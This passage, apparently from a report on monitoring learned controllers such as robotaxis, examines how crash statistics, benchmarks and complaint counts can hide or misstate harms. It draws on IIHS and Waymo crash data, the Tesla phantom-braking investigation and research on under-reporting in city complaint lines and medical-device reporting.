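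Perren and colleagues then made two selections, one that assumed all the data were available and one for immediate use. The first included whether the vehicle correctly detected objects and whether it responded properly to events. The second dropped both and kept four groups of measures: distance from other road users, handovers from automated to manual control, speed and acceleration, and traffic offences. Dropping them was practical, but "proper response" is the indicator that best matches the emergency-vehicle claim. A count of traffic offences might catch some failures to yield, although the researchers suspect that vehicles will not detect every offence. None of the four groups directly measures delay to an ambulance or traffic pushed onto another street.

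Both sets focus on the vehicle. UC Davis' *Safety Metrics*, a project on heavy automated trucks, also considers onboard safety drivers and remote operators. It covers the transfer of control between the automation and a human, when each may act as if the other were driving. The metrics cover how these workers and the truck interact, so a haulage company would need other metrics for the cyclists and residents the truck passes.

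Robotaxi companies have published less about how they choose what to monitor. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that monitoring in service shows whether the company's cars still meet the metrics on which it approved them. This is a sensible check for deterioration, but it can't reveal a harm for which the approval had no metric. Schubert and colleagues assume that companies such as Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi firm Zoox have defined processes for selecting performance indicators, but in 2026 the researchers knew of no public one. Without a published process, an outsider can't tell whether a company considered a harm and rejected a metric for it or never thought of the harm.

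### Whether one net-risk figure is enough

Much public debate about automated cars uses a single test, whether they cause less total harm than human drivers. Safety engineers call this a *positive risk balance*. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines a United Nations regulation and a European Union regulation that also use human driving as the baseline. The review finds it unclear how anyone would address issues beyond net accident statistics under these rules.

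Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They want automated cars to meet five further criteria: no transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, almost no negligent driving, conformity with industry safety standards, an acceptable level of risk for each behaviour, and attention to ethics and equity.

Koopman and Widen argue in part that the net figure is hard to calculate fairly. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so the choice of roads alone can make a fleet look much better or worse than human drivers. New cars also have safety equipment that many older cars lack. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which drivers who used one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. With the feature on, the same cars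 were still much safer than the average American car. The better equipment hides the harm done by the automation, an effect they call a *risk subsidy*. To detect that harm, an operator has to compare similar cars with and without the learned controller.

They also argued that robotaxis had driven too little to show any effect on deaths. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and robotaxi companies at the time claimed only 1 to 3 million miles each. This objection is weaker now, because Waymo drives more than ten times as far in a single quarter in California alone. But software updates still make it hard to add the miles together, as they also pointed out.

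Their objection about risk transfer holds however much data the operator has. Suppose that 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. After automated cars arrive, 10 die in cars and 40 on foot. Total deaths have halved, but pedestrian deaths have doubled. The net figure would be accurate but would not show that pedestrians, who gained nothing from the cars, were now in more danger. Koopman and Widen list groups whose risk an operator should check separately, including children, older people, cyclists, road workers, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart also recommended that automated vehicles should not be more dangerous for one group of road users, even if they are safer overall.

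Counting crashes by legal blame can also distort a total. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The law blames the driver behind each time, so the fleet's count of at-fault crashes would be zero. They want operators to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and all crashes.

The best argument for one headline figure is that people die while deployment is delayed. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND argued in 2017 for deploying automated cars once they are modestly safer than human drivers, and their report popularised a margin of 10%. If somebody can block deployment over any single criterion, a city could keep out cars that would have saved hundreds of people because one small group fared slightly worse. A total also counts every death equally, and a company that must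 publish the same number every year has less room to choose flattering statistics than one that publishes twenty. When results are split among twenty groups, a few groups will probably look worse by chance.

These are good reasons to publish a net figure and to be careful with vetoes, but operators still need figures for each group. Someone who would accept 20 more pedestrian deaths to prevent 70 deaths in cars needs both numbers to know that this is the choice. An operator looking for side effects needs them even more, because in a net figure, a large benefit to one group can cancel out a harm to another.

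### Harms nobody has thought of

Claims, assumptions and lists of affected people all depend on what someone can imagine, and Leveson describes several ways imagination fails. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of a cause, and may treat it as impossible if they can't think of one. They often stop searching after finding one explanation. They are also better at imagining a sudden, dramatic failure than a slow build-up, such as truck drivers abandoning an exit one by one.

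Operators can identify more hazards and losses with outside help. UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts that remind engineers of unusual conditions. Fire crews, bus planners and residents can describe losses that a software team would not think of, if the operator asks them before choosing the metrics. But Koopman and Widen warn that public roads may have many hazards that are each very rare, so any review will miss some.

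An operator can also count events that its analysis did not predict, whether or not they caused harm. A rising count suggests that the world or the controller has changed in ways the metrics don't cover. But the count includes only events that appear in a record somebody reads, and the first diverted trucks in Emeryville would not have appeared in one.

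## What accident counts can and cannot show

Operators usually cite a low number of crashes as evidence that a learned controller is safe. Crash records are useful because the harm is obvious, companies must often report it by law, and anyone can compare the totals with those for human drivers. But serious crashes are rare, so a dangerous fleet can go a long time without one.

### What a record without crashes shows

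Suppose that a certain kind of crash happens at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile and that each crash is independent of the others. The chance of having none in $n$ miles is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for $\lambda$:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

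After $n$ miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A fleet that has driven a million miles without injuring anyone could still have a true rate of three injuries per million miles. American drivers had 0.77 reported injuries per million miles in 2013, so the fleet's clean record doesn't rule out an injury rate almost four times theirs.

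*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years.

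That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If deaths occur, the operator has to estimate the death rate from them, with an uncertainty of about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a fraction of the estimate, where $x$ is the number of deaths. Getting within 20% of the true rate takes $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or 96 deaths, and a fleet with the human death rate would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many occurred. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer.

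| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate lies within 20% of an estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A fleet 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing from deaths alone that a fleet is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles of driving. These estimates are optimistic because they are based on a fixed, known rate for human drivers. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because of better car design. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation and tests of specific scenarios.

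One objection is that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that nobody builds such a car without many precautions, so the miles should be judged by how much they add to the confidence people already had. Suppose a car's true rate is either one death per billion miles or three per 100 million. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who was already 90% sure of the lower rate should be over 99% sure, while someone who started at 10% should be only about 67% sure. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting point.

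### How long a doubled rate takes to show

An operator looking for side effects often wants to know whether something has become worse. Suppose it expects 10 events over some stretch of driving and sets an alarm to go off at 16 or more. If the true rate has not changed, chance alone will set off the alarm about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the alarm will go off about 84% of the time.

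The alarm works much less well when fewer events are expected. An alarm with a similar false-alarm rate detects about 73% of doublings when eight events are expected, but fewer than 40% when two are expected. As a rule of thumb, detecting a doubled rate takes enough driving to produce eight to ten events at the old rate. That is about 10 million miles for an event that normally happens once per million miles, and about a billion miles for one that happens once per 100 million miles, as road deaths roughly do.

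Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, its fleet covers 10 million miles in under three weeks but would take five years to cover a billion, during which the software would change many times. The same arithmetic applies to other controllers. If a cooling plant loses control of its temperature once every 1,000 days, it would take about 27 years of data from a single site to show that the rate had doubled.

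### The IIHS comparison

There are now enough robotaxi data to show a clear difference from human drivers in the rate of crashes of all severities. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, released a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called it some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer.

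Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed most of them:

| Step | Reports left |
|---|---|
| All reports filed | 1,692 |
| Without duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Without events off public roads, events that weren't crashes, cars under manual control and two missing narratives | 736 |
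| Serious enough that a reasonable person would, or might, have told the police | 159 |
| Waymo cars only | 89 |
| Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

The fourth step matters most because the figures for human drivers come from police records, which omit most scrapes, whereas companies had to report almost any contact. The researchers read each narrative and asked whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but usually not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

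Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in that period, so 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers on comparable roads in the same urban areas, which was 4.06 per million miles.

The count of 64 crashes is subject to chance. For a count this large, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the count, which is 8, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 48 to 80. This corresponds to 0.97 to 1.60 crashes per million miles, or 61% to 76% below the human rate, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The table gives intervals for each city, calculated with an exact method that also works for small counts.

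| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% below | 66% to 84% below |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% below | 4% to 58% below |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% below | 37% to 89% below |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% above | 87% below to 274% above |
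| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% below | 60% to 76% below |

AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* refers to Waymo's result in Austin, which is based on only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% above. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that figure is equally sensitive to a single crash because it is based on only three.

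The absence of deaths is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Human drivers in these areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's 50 million miles would average 1.1 fatal crashes and would have none about a third of the time.

The judgement about which crashes to count is a bigger worry than chance. If Teoh and colleagues had counted only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they were sure of, the rate would have been 88% below the human one. If they had counted all 372 that remained after the third step, it would have been 83% above. The cautious "maybe" cases make 68% below a reasonable middle figure, and the police were involved in a far larger share of the crashes the researchers judged reportable than of the others. But a critic and a company could still reach opposite conclusions from honest counts of the same database.

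### Why crash records are hard to compare

NHTSA's database contains reports filed under its Standing General Order (SGO), which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The regulator wanted to find defects, and the reports are useful for that even if nobody can calculate a crash rate from them, but they are harder to use for comparing fleets.

The order does not require companies to report their mileage, though Waymo publishes its own voluntarily. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that passed the same filter, but without its mileage Teoh and colleagues could not tell whether that was many or few. The reports also contain duplicates. General Motors and Cruise each filed one for the same crash, as did Waymo and the contractor that employed its test drivers.

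Human drivers don't report around half of their crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They may want to avoid higher insurance premiums, whereas a robotaxi company that hides a crash risks its business. Unless researchers correct for this difference in reporting, human drivers will look safer than they are.

An amendment to the order, in force since 16 June 2025, raised the reporting threshold for property damage to $1,000, close to the usual threshold for police reports. This should spare researchers much of the filtering, but it also makes counts from before and after the change hard to compare, because a fleet that drove exactly as before would have reported fewer crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* shows Waymo's reported crashes falling from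 about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The rule change probably explains part of that drop. The raw count in Los Angeles County, however, rose from 69 crashes in 2024 to 219 in 2025 because Waymo had many more cars on the road.

Carmakers and their critics now want to change the order again. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's trade group, complains that the data are not adjusted for miles driven or fleet size, and that a minor bump can cost over $1,000 when it damages a sensor. It wants to end reporting of minor property damage and of all crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Dropping small crashes would make the remaining reports easier to compare but would discard the most frequent events, the ones that can reveal a change quickly. Requiring companies to report mileage would address the first complaint without discarding those events.

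Empty cars make injury figures especially hard to interpret. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Part of Waymo's advantage on injuries therefore comes from having fewer people in its cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that this may be a real benefit to the public, unless the empty cars add enough traffic to cancel it.

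### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest figures cover more than five times as many miles as the IIHS study. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 185 crashes against a human benchmark of about 1,026. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or roughly three instead of 58. Waymo also claims 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, which suggests that the three cyclist crashes in the IIHS data were a poor guide.

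A count of zero accidents can be strong evidence when the expected number is large. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, while the company expected human drivers to have 11 over the same distance. If that benchmark is right, a fleet with the human crash rate would have no such crashes over that distance about once in 60,000 tries.

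The 82% figure depends on the accuracy of the benchmark, which Waymo itself calculates from police records. Waymo weights the records towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figures on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this last correction, the 82% would be about 73%.

The benchmark's geographic weighting matters more than its correction for unreported crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark through the end of 2025 was 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculated about 1.3. The correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because the IIHS study area includes Oakland and many suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. Weighting the benchmark toward the streets Waymo's cars use seems fairer for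 judging how well they handle them, but it makes the result depend on a model that few readers could check.

Waymo publishes the identifiers of the crash reports it uses so that outsiders can repeat the count. An earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a journal. In 2025, the company stopped displaying police-reported crashes on its public page because, it said, California's records miss many crashes with only property damage (Waymo, 2025). It kept the results available for download.

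The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the cities have almost no snow and that the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on deaths alone. At the human rate in the IIHS data, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes two in Waymo's main cities before the end of June, neither apparently Waymo's fault. If there were no others, a fleet with the human rate would have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer. That is encouraging, but much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

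Even so, two groups using different benchmarks and counting rules both found a reduction in injuries of just over 80%. No plausible correction for unreported crashes or empty cars would eliminate a reduction that large. Injury is also the harm people fear most from a driverless car, and a monitoring scheme that tracked only ambulance delays and traffic noise would miss the main benefit the cars seem to bring.

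### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say Tesla's safety claims rest on much weaker comparisons. In June 2026 they wrote to NHTSA about the company's Full Self-Driving software, which still requires an attentive driver. Tesla's finance chief had reportedly called a car using it "10x safer" than a human-driven one. Relying on a Reuters investigation, the senators criticise four choices in Tesla's method (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

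Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off in its own cars, but compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes that require a tow don't set off an airbag. Suppose two fleets are equally safe, and each has 100 crashes that require a tow, 40 of which also set off an airbag. If an analyst compares the 40 from one fleet with the 100 from the other, the first fleet appears 60% safer.

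Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older, so some of the lower crash risk in its figures comes from newer safety equipment. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, an earlier study of one manufacturer's crash rates, also adjusted for road type and driver age, because people use driver assistance more on some roads than on others.

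Crash counts also depend on how recently the software must have been on for a crash to count. Tesla attributes a crash to the software only if it was on within the last five seconds, whereas the SGO uses 30. If a driver sees the car heading for a barrier, takes over and hits the barrier eight seconds later, Tesla's count omits the crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to adopt the five-second window, citing an international rule. But a company that uses a shorter window than its comparison data will look safer even if its cars drive no better.

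Tesla collects crash data automatically over the mobile network. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report, so the crashes missing from the data would tend to be the worst ones.

The senators' letter shows that Tesla's published figures are not enough to determine whether its software is more dangerous than an ordinary driver. The senators are critics of Tesla and did not recalculate the company's rate, so their letter does not show that the software is more dangerous. Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the software together. If attentive drivers correct most of the software's mistakes, the crash rate could stay low even if the software were unfit to drive alone.

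### Harm that accident counts omit

Even if a company reports every crash, counts its miles correctly and uses a fair benchmark, its crash rate leaves out any harm that involves no collision. A robotaxi usually adds nothing to the total when it blocks an ambulance, drives past a stopped school bus or has a near miss. The SGO does not require reports of such events, but the senators want NHTSA to collect them.

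Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. Suppose a robotaxi brakes without reason, and the driver behind swerves and hits a cyclist. The SGO may require a report if someone alleges that the robotaxi contributed. But police records don't list human-driven cars that weren't touched, so Waymo leaves out its own untouched cars to keep the comparison consistent. This could hide harm if robotaxis cause other people to crash more often than human drivers do.

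A fleet's crash rate also counts only crashes involving its own vehicles, so it misses harm that the controller moves elsewhere, such as a crash involving a diverted truck in Emeryville. Nor does a rate per mile account for the extra traffic from empty vehicles. If nearly half of Waymo's miles during the IIHS study had been empty, as they were in California in the third quarter of 2026, its 1.28 crashes per million miles would have been about 2.5 crashes for every million miles driven with a rider. That is still about 39% below the human rate, rather than 68%. Human taxi drivers also cover empty miles, so the fair figure is probably between 39% and 68%.

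Finally, a good average can hide a rare failure. In October 2023, Cruise stopped driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In a table of totals, that crash counts the same as a dented bumper. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Phil Koopman, who thinks safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

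A serious new fault can be hard to detect from the total number of crashes. At its current rate, Waymo would have about 34 injury crashes in a quarter in which its cars drove 50 million miles. If an update introduced a fault in handling children who step out from behind parked cars, and the fault injured one child every 10 million miles, the expected total would rise to 39. Chance alone moves the count by about six in either direction, so nobody watching the total would have reason to act.

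Someone who read the individual reports might notice five children hurt in the same way. Waymo's engineers can look for such patterns in their own recordings. Outsiders have only the narratives in the federal database, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of them.

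## What complaint counts can and cannot show

People can complain about harm that never appears in a crash report, such as noise, delay or a fright at a crossing, so operators often cite a low number of complaints alongside a low number of crashes. But most people who suffer a harm never complain, and the share who do can change while the harm stays the same.

### From harm to complaint

A complaint reaches the operator only if someone notices the harm, connects it with the controller, reports it, and sends the report to someone who passes it on. If a controller harms $N$ people, the expected number of complaints is

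$$C = N \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{attribute}} \times p_{\text{report}} \times p_{\text{reach}}$$

Each $p$ is the share of people who complete that step, out of those who completed the previous one. This table uses invented shares for a hypothetical freeway controller that pushes trucks onto residential streets and harms 10,000 people there.

| Step | Share | People left |
|---|---|---|
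| Suffer the harm | | 10,000 |
| Notice it | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribute it to the controller | 20% | 1,000 |
| Report it | 5% | 50 |
| Have their report reach the operator | 50% | 25 |

The operator receives 25 complaints, one for every 400 people harmed. It can't work out from these complaints that 10,000 people were harmed unless it knows the shares. The same 25 complaints would represent only 625 people if every share were twice as high, and 160,000 if every share were half as high.

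By the rule of three, a record with no complaints is compatible with an expected count of up to about three. If one in every 400 harmed people complains, that corresponds to up to about 1,200 people harmed.

The count can also change while the harm stays the same. Suppose a newspaper reports on the trucks, so that 60% of those who notice the noise now blame the controller, and 10% of those people report it. Complaints rise from 25 to 150. A year later, residents think complaining is pointless, and only 1% of those who blame the controller still report it. Complaints fall to 15, fewer than before the article, although the trucks still disturb the same 10,000 people.

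### Who uses city complaint lines

New York's 311 service, which takes complaints about problems such as potholes and broken boilers, receives more than 3 million reports a year. When a neighbourhood sends in few reports, officials can't tell from the number alone whether it has few problems or residents who don't report them.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. The first call about a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there. Any further calls before an inspector arrives show how often people report a problem known to exist. Suppose ten fallen trees each wait ten days for an inspector after the first call, and residents make 20 further calls about them. That is 20 calls in 100 tree-days, or one call every five days for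 each tree. If people call at a steady rate, a tree lies there for about five days, on average, before anyone reports it.

The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, they estimated an average reporting delay of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less urgent trouble with roots, sewers or pavements, the delays were 111 and 221 days. After they allowed for the type of problem, residents of some neighbourhoods still reported three times as quickly as residents of others. Reports came faster from areas that were denser, richer and whiter, and that had more college graduates. They also found large differences between neighbourhoods in Chicago, though some of the demographic patterns differed.

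Inspections provide another check on complaint counts. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, compared 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million inspections, leaving out inspections that a complaint had probably prompted. Where inspectors found equally bad conditions, residents complained more in areas with older populations, higher incomes, and more white residents and graduates. Estimates from a model that used both complaints and inspections correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspectors' ratings as estimates from a model that used complaints alone.

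*Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found that residents of some neighbourhoods hardly used 311 even when they had no heat or hot water. Income, household type and language proficiency all affected whether people complained.

These differences become dangerous when engineers adjust a controller to reduce complaints. Suppose it sends 100 trucks a day through each of two districts, and the operator gets 30 complaints from the first and 10 from the second because residents of the first complain three times as readily. If the engineers move all the trucks to the second district, complaints fall from 40 to about 20, even though just as many trucks use residential streets and all of them now pass through the district where people are less likely to complain.

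### Under-reporting by professionals

Regulators hear about very few of the faults in hospital devices, even though trained staff work with these devices every day. Staff have good reason to report faults, because a faulty pump or monitor can injure a patient, and many countries have an official system for doing so.

*Medical Devices*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), cites a study of ten hospitals in which the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), knew of fewer than 1% of device problems. GAO also found that hospital staff told manufacturers about only 51% of the problems with defective equipment, and that hospitals made 83% of their reports orally, without formally documenting them. Manufacturers and distributors often just repaired or replaced the device. That may have solved the problem for one hospital, but nobody could compare it with the same fault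 elsewhere. GAO accepted that the FDA might not need to know about every problem, but thought no system could be effective if it missed 99% of them.

These American figures date from the 1980s, but under-reporting has continued. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of several thousand health professionals. About 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys. A single report in a whole career was enough to count, so staff probably reported an even smaller share of events.

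Many people who experience a problem with a device don't know where to report it. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* found that over 66% of intensive-care nurses at one Saudi hospital had experienced technical faults or errors in using devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system. The Saudi regulator received 26 reports in 2011, 410 in 2012 and 68 in 2013. Device safety is unlikely to have changed that much in two years. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* lists other barriers, including fear of blame and the belief that reporting achieves nothing.

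Asking for reports can greatly increase the count. The FDA set up MedSun, a network of mostly hospitals, to overcome under-reporting. According to GAO, the agency had previously received 0.045 reports per hospital, while MedSun's members sent about 7.5 per hospital each year. If the earlier figure is also annual, the rate rose more than 160-fold. Hospitals that join such a network may be more willing to report than others, but an increase this large must come mainly from better reporting. An operator that opens a new complaint line should expect a jump for the same reason, and should open the line well before launch to establish a baseline.

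### Temperature complaints in buildings

Complaint counts are a much better measure for heating and cooling. Office workers feel the temperature directly, know that the building controls it and usually have a number to call. *Statistical Analysis of Unsolicited Thermal Sensation Complaints in Commercial Buildings* (Federspiel, 1998) examined complaint logs from 690 buildings. The approximately 7,500 people who worked at one site in Texas made 2,323 complaints in a year about being too hot or too cold.

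Federspiel found that most of these complaints resulted from faults and poor control, rather than from fussy people whom no temperature would satisfy. About 96.5% of the complaints would not have occurred if the rooms had stayed between 70°F and 75°F. The complaint log was therefore a reasonable way to detect faults.

The complaint count was a much poorer measure of how many people were uncomfortable. Federspiel points out that a complaint probably means someone is dissatisfied, but that people can be dissatisfied without complaining. *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied* analysed a survey of 52,980 people in 351 office buildings and found that 43% were dissatisfied with the temperature. If the same share applied at the Texas site, about 3,200 people there were dissatisfied. If each was too hot or too cold on only 20 days a year, the site had one complaint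 for every 28 person-days of discomfort. This is only a rough estimate, because the survey covered different buildings and the 20 days are a guess.

People may also wait before they call to complain. Those who complained of heat in Texas reported an average temperature of 79.9°F, although clothed, seated people start to sweat at about 75°F. A learned controller that saved electricity by letting rooms warm to 77°F might therefore make many people uncomfortable before complaints rose much.

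Complaint rates bear some relation to discomfort. Wang, Federspiel and Arens (2005) compared them with satisfaction ratings and concluded that the relationship supported a new method of estimating the cost of discomfort. A building manager who knows this relationship can learn something about discomfort from a complaint rate, but the relationship would not carry over to a robotaxi company, because its cars mostly affect people who have no number to call.

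### Sudden braking in Teslas

In 2021, Tesla owners began complaining to NHTSA that their cars braked on the highway for no apparent reason. Drivers called it "phantom braking". It happened while software, ranging from adaptive cruise control to Full Self-Driving, was controlling the car's speed.

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency had received 354 complaints in nine months, none of which involved a crash or an injury. Crash counts alone would have given it no reason to investigate.

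The drivers' descriptions also gave the investigators leads. NHTSA (2026) reports that a typical car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's own data corresponded to its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

The complaint count was a much worse guide to how often the braking occurred. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that NHTSA received about 250 complaints in the two weeks after the Washington Post covered the problem in early February, compared with 107 in the previous three months and 34 in the 22 months before that. The weekly rate rose about 15-fold after the article, but the braking itself is very unlikely to have increased that much in two weeks. Owners who had already experienced the problem probably reported it because they now knew that it had a name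 and that a regulator wanted to hear about it.

Tesla released software updates aimed at the braking in February and March 2022. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) asked the company for data, the number of complaints had more than doubled to 758. Many of the new complaints may have described braking that happened before the updates, and the investigation had attracted publicity, so the increase does not show that the updates made the problem worse.

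NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it, without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA had received 1,182 reports directly, while Tesla had 25,731, about 22 times as many. A regulator that relied only on complaints sent to it would have seen a small fraction of the reports Tesla had.

The investigators identified no collisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer had mentioned at least one complaint of an injury, but NHTSA's final table lists no injuries. Drivers could override the braking with the accelerator, the cars stayed in their lanes, and NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard low. It also noted that reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It did not conclude that the cars had no safety defect, and it kept the right to act later.

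The absence of collisions is a better reason for closing the case than the fall in reports. The updates may explain that fall, but owners may also have got used to the braking, stopped using the feature or given up on complaining. To separate these explanations, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars still braked without cause per mile driven with the feature on.

### Harms that nobody chose to measure

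The strongest reason to collect complaints is that people can describe harms that the operator does not measure. One of Federspiel's logs had 36 complaint codes but none for air quality. When he searched the comments that staff had typed, he found 317 complaints about smells, dust or bad air that totals by code would not have revealed. They made up nearly 15% of all the complaints about the indoor environment.

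Even a few poor reports can be useful. Health professionals in Croatia sent the national regulator only 85 reports about medical devices in ten years. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* (Šimunović, Kranjčec and colleagues, 2023) rated 61% of them "unqualified", the lowest grade. Yet about 68% of the 85 reports had an important effect on how manufacturers monitored their devices, and some led directly to corrective action. Nobody could have estimated a failure rate from 85 reports, but one clear report is enough for a manufacturer to learn that a particular failure is possible.

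A complaint can be wrong about the cause. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* examined free-text reports about a contraceptive implant and warned that they could suggest, but not prove, a link between the device and the reported problems. The reports also couldn't be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers did not know how many people had the implant. Complaints about a learned controller have the same limits, although the operator can often check a specific complaint against the controller's logs.

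### Getting more from complaints

Someone should read every complaint, or at least a random sample if there are thousands, before sorting them into categories, and look for unusual details that appear in several independent reports. If three people describe a robotaxi creeping towards them at a crossing, the operator should investigate, whatever the total for the month. The operator should also record the date of each incident separately from the date of the complaint. Otherwise, a burst of complaints about old incidents after a news story will look like a new fault.

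A map of complaints can reveal a cluster that a citywide total hides, but it also depends on who complains. The operator can partly correct for this with Liu and colleagues' method if several people independently report the same incident, such as a robotaxi stuck across a junction. The method does not work well for private problems, such as noise in one family's bedroom. The operator can also send people to inspect areas where reporting is slow. New York's parks department was considering such inspections in areas with low reporting rates.

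Bystanders need a way to complain without an account. A robotaxi can display a phone number and a vehicle number that pedestrians can read, and the operator can take calls in the languages people speak along its routes. Complaining about a freeway controller is harder because residents such as those in Emeryville see only the trucks. A complaint form should therefore ask what has changed on the street and leave the operator to work out why. In the example at the start of this section, if residents didn't have to attribute the noise to the controller and the other shares stayed the same, the operator would receive 125 complaints instead of 25.

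A survey of a random sample can then estimate how many affected people each complaint represents. Suppose 100,000 adults live in the affected area, and the operator asks 1,000 of them whether trucks woke them in the past month. If 50 say yes, trucks woke an estimated 5,000 adults, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3,650 to 6,350. If the operator received 25 complaints that month, each complaint represents about 200 adults who were woken, with an interval of about 146 to 254.

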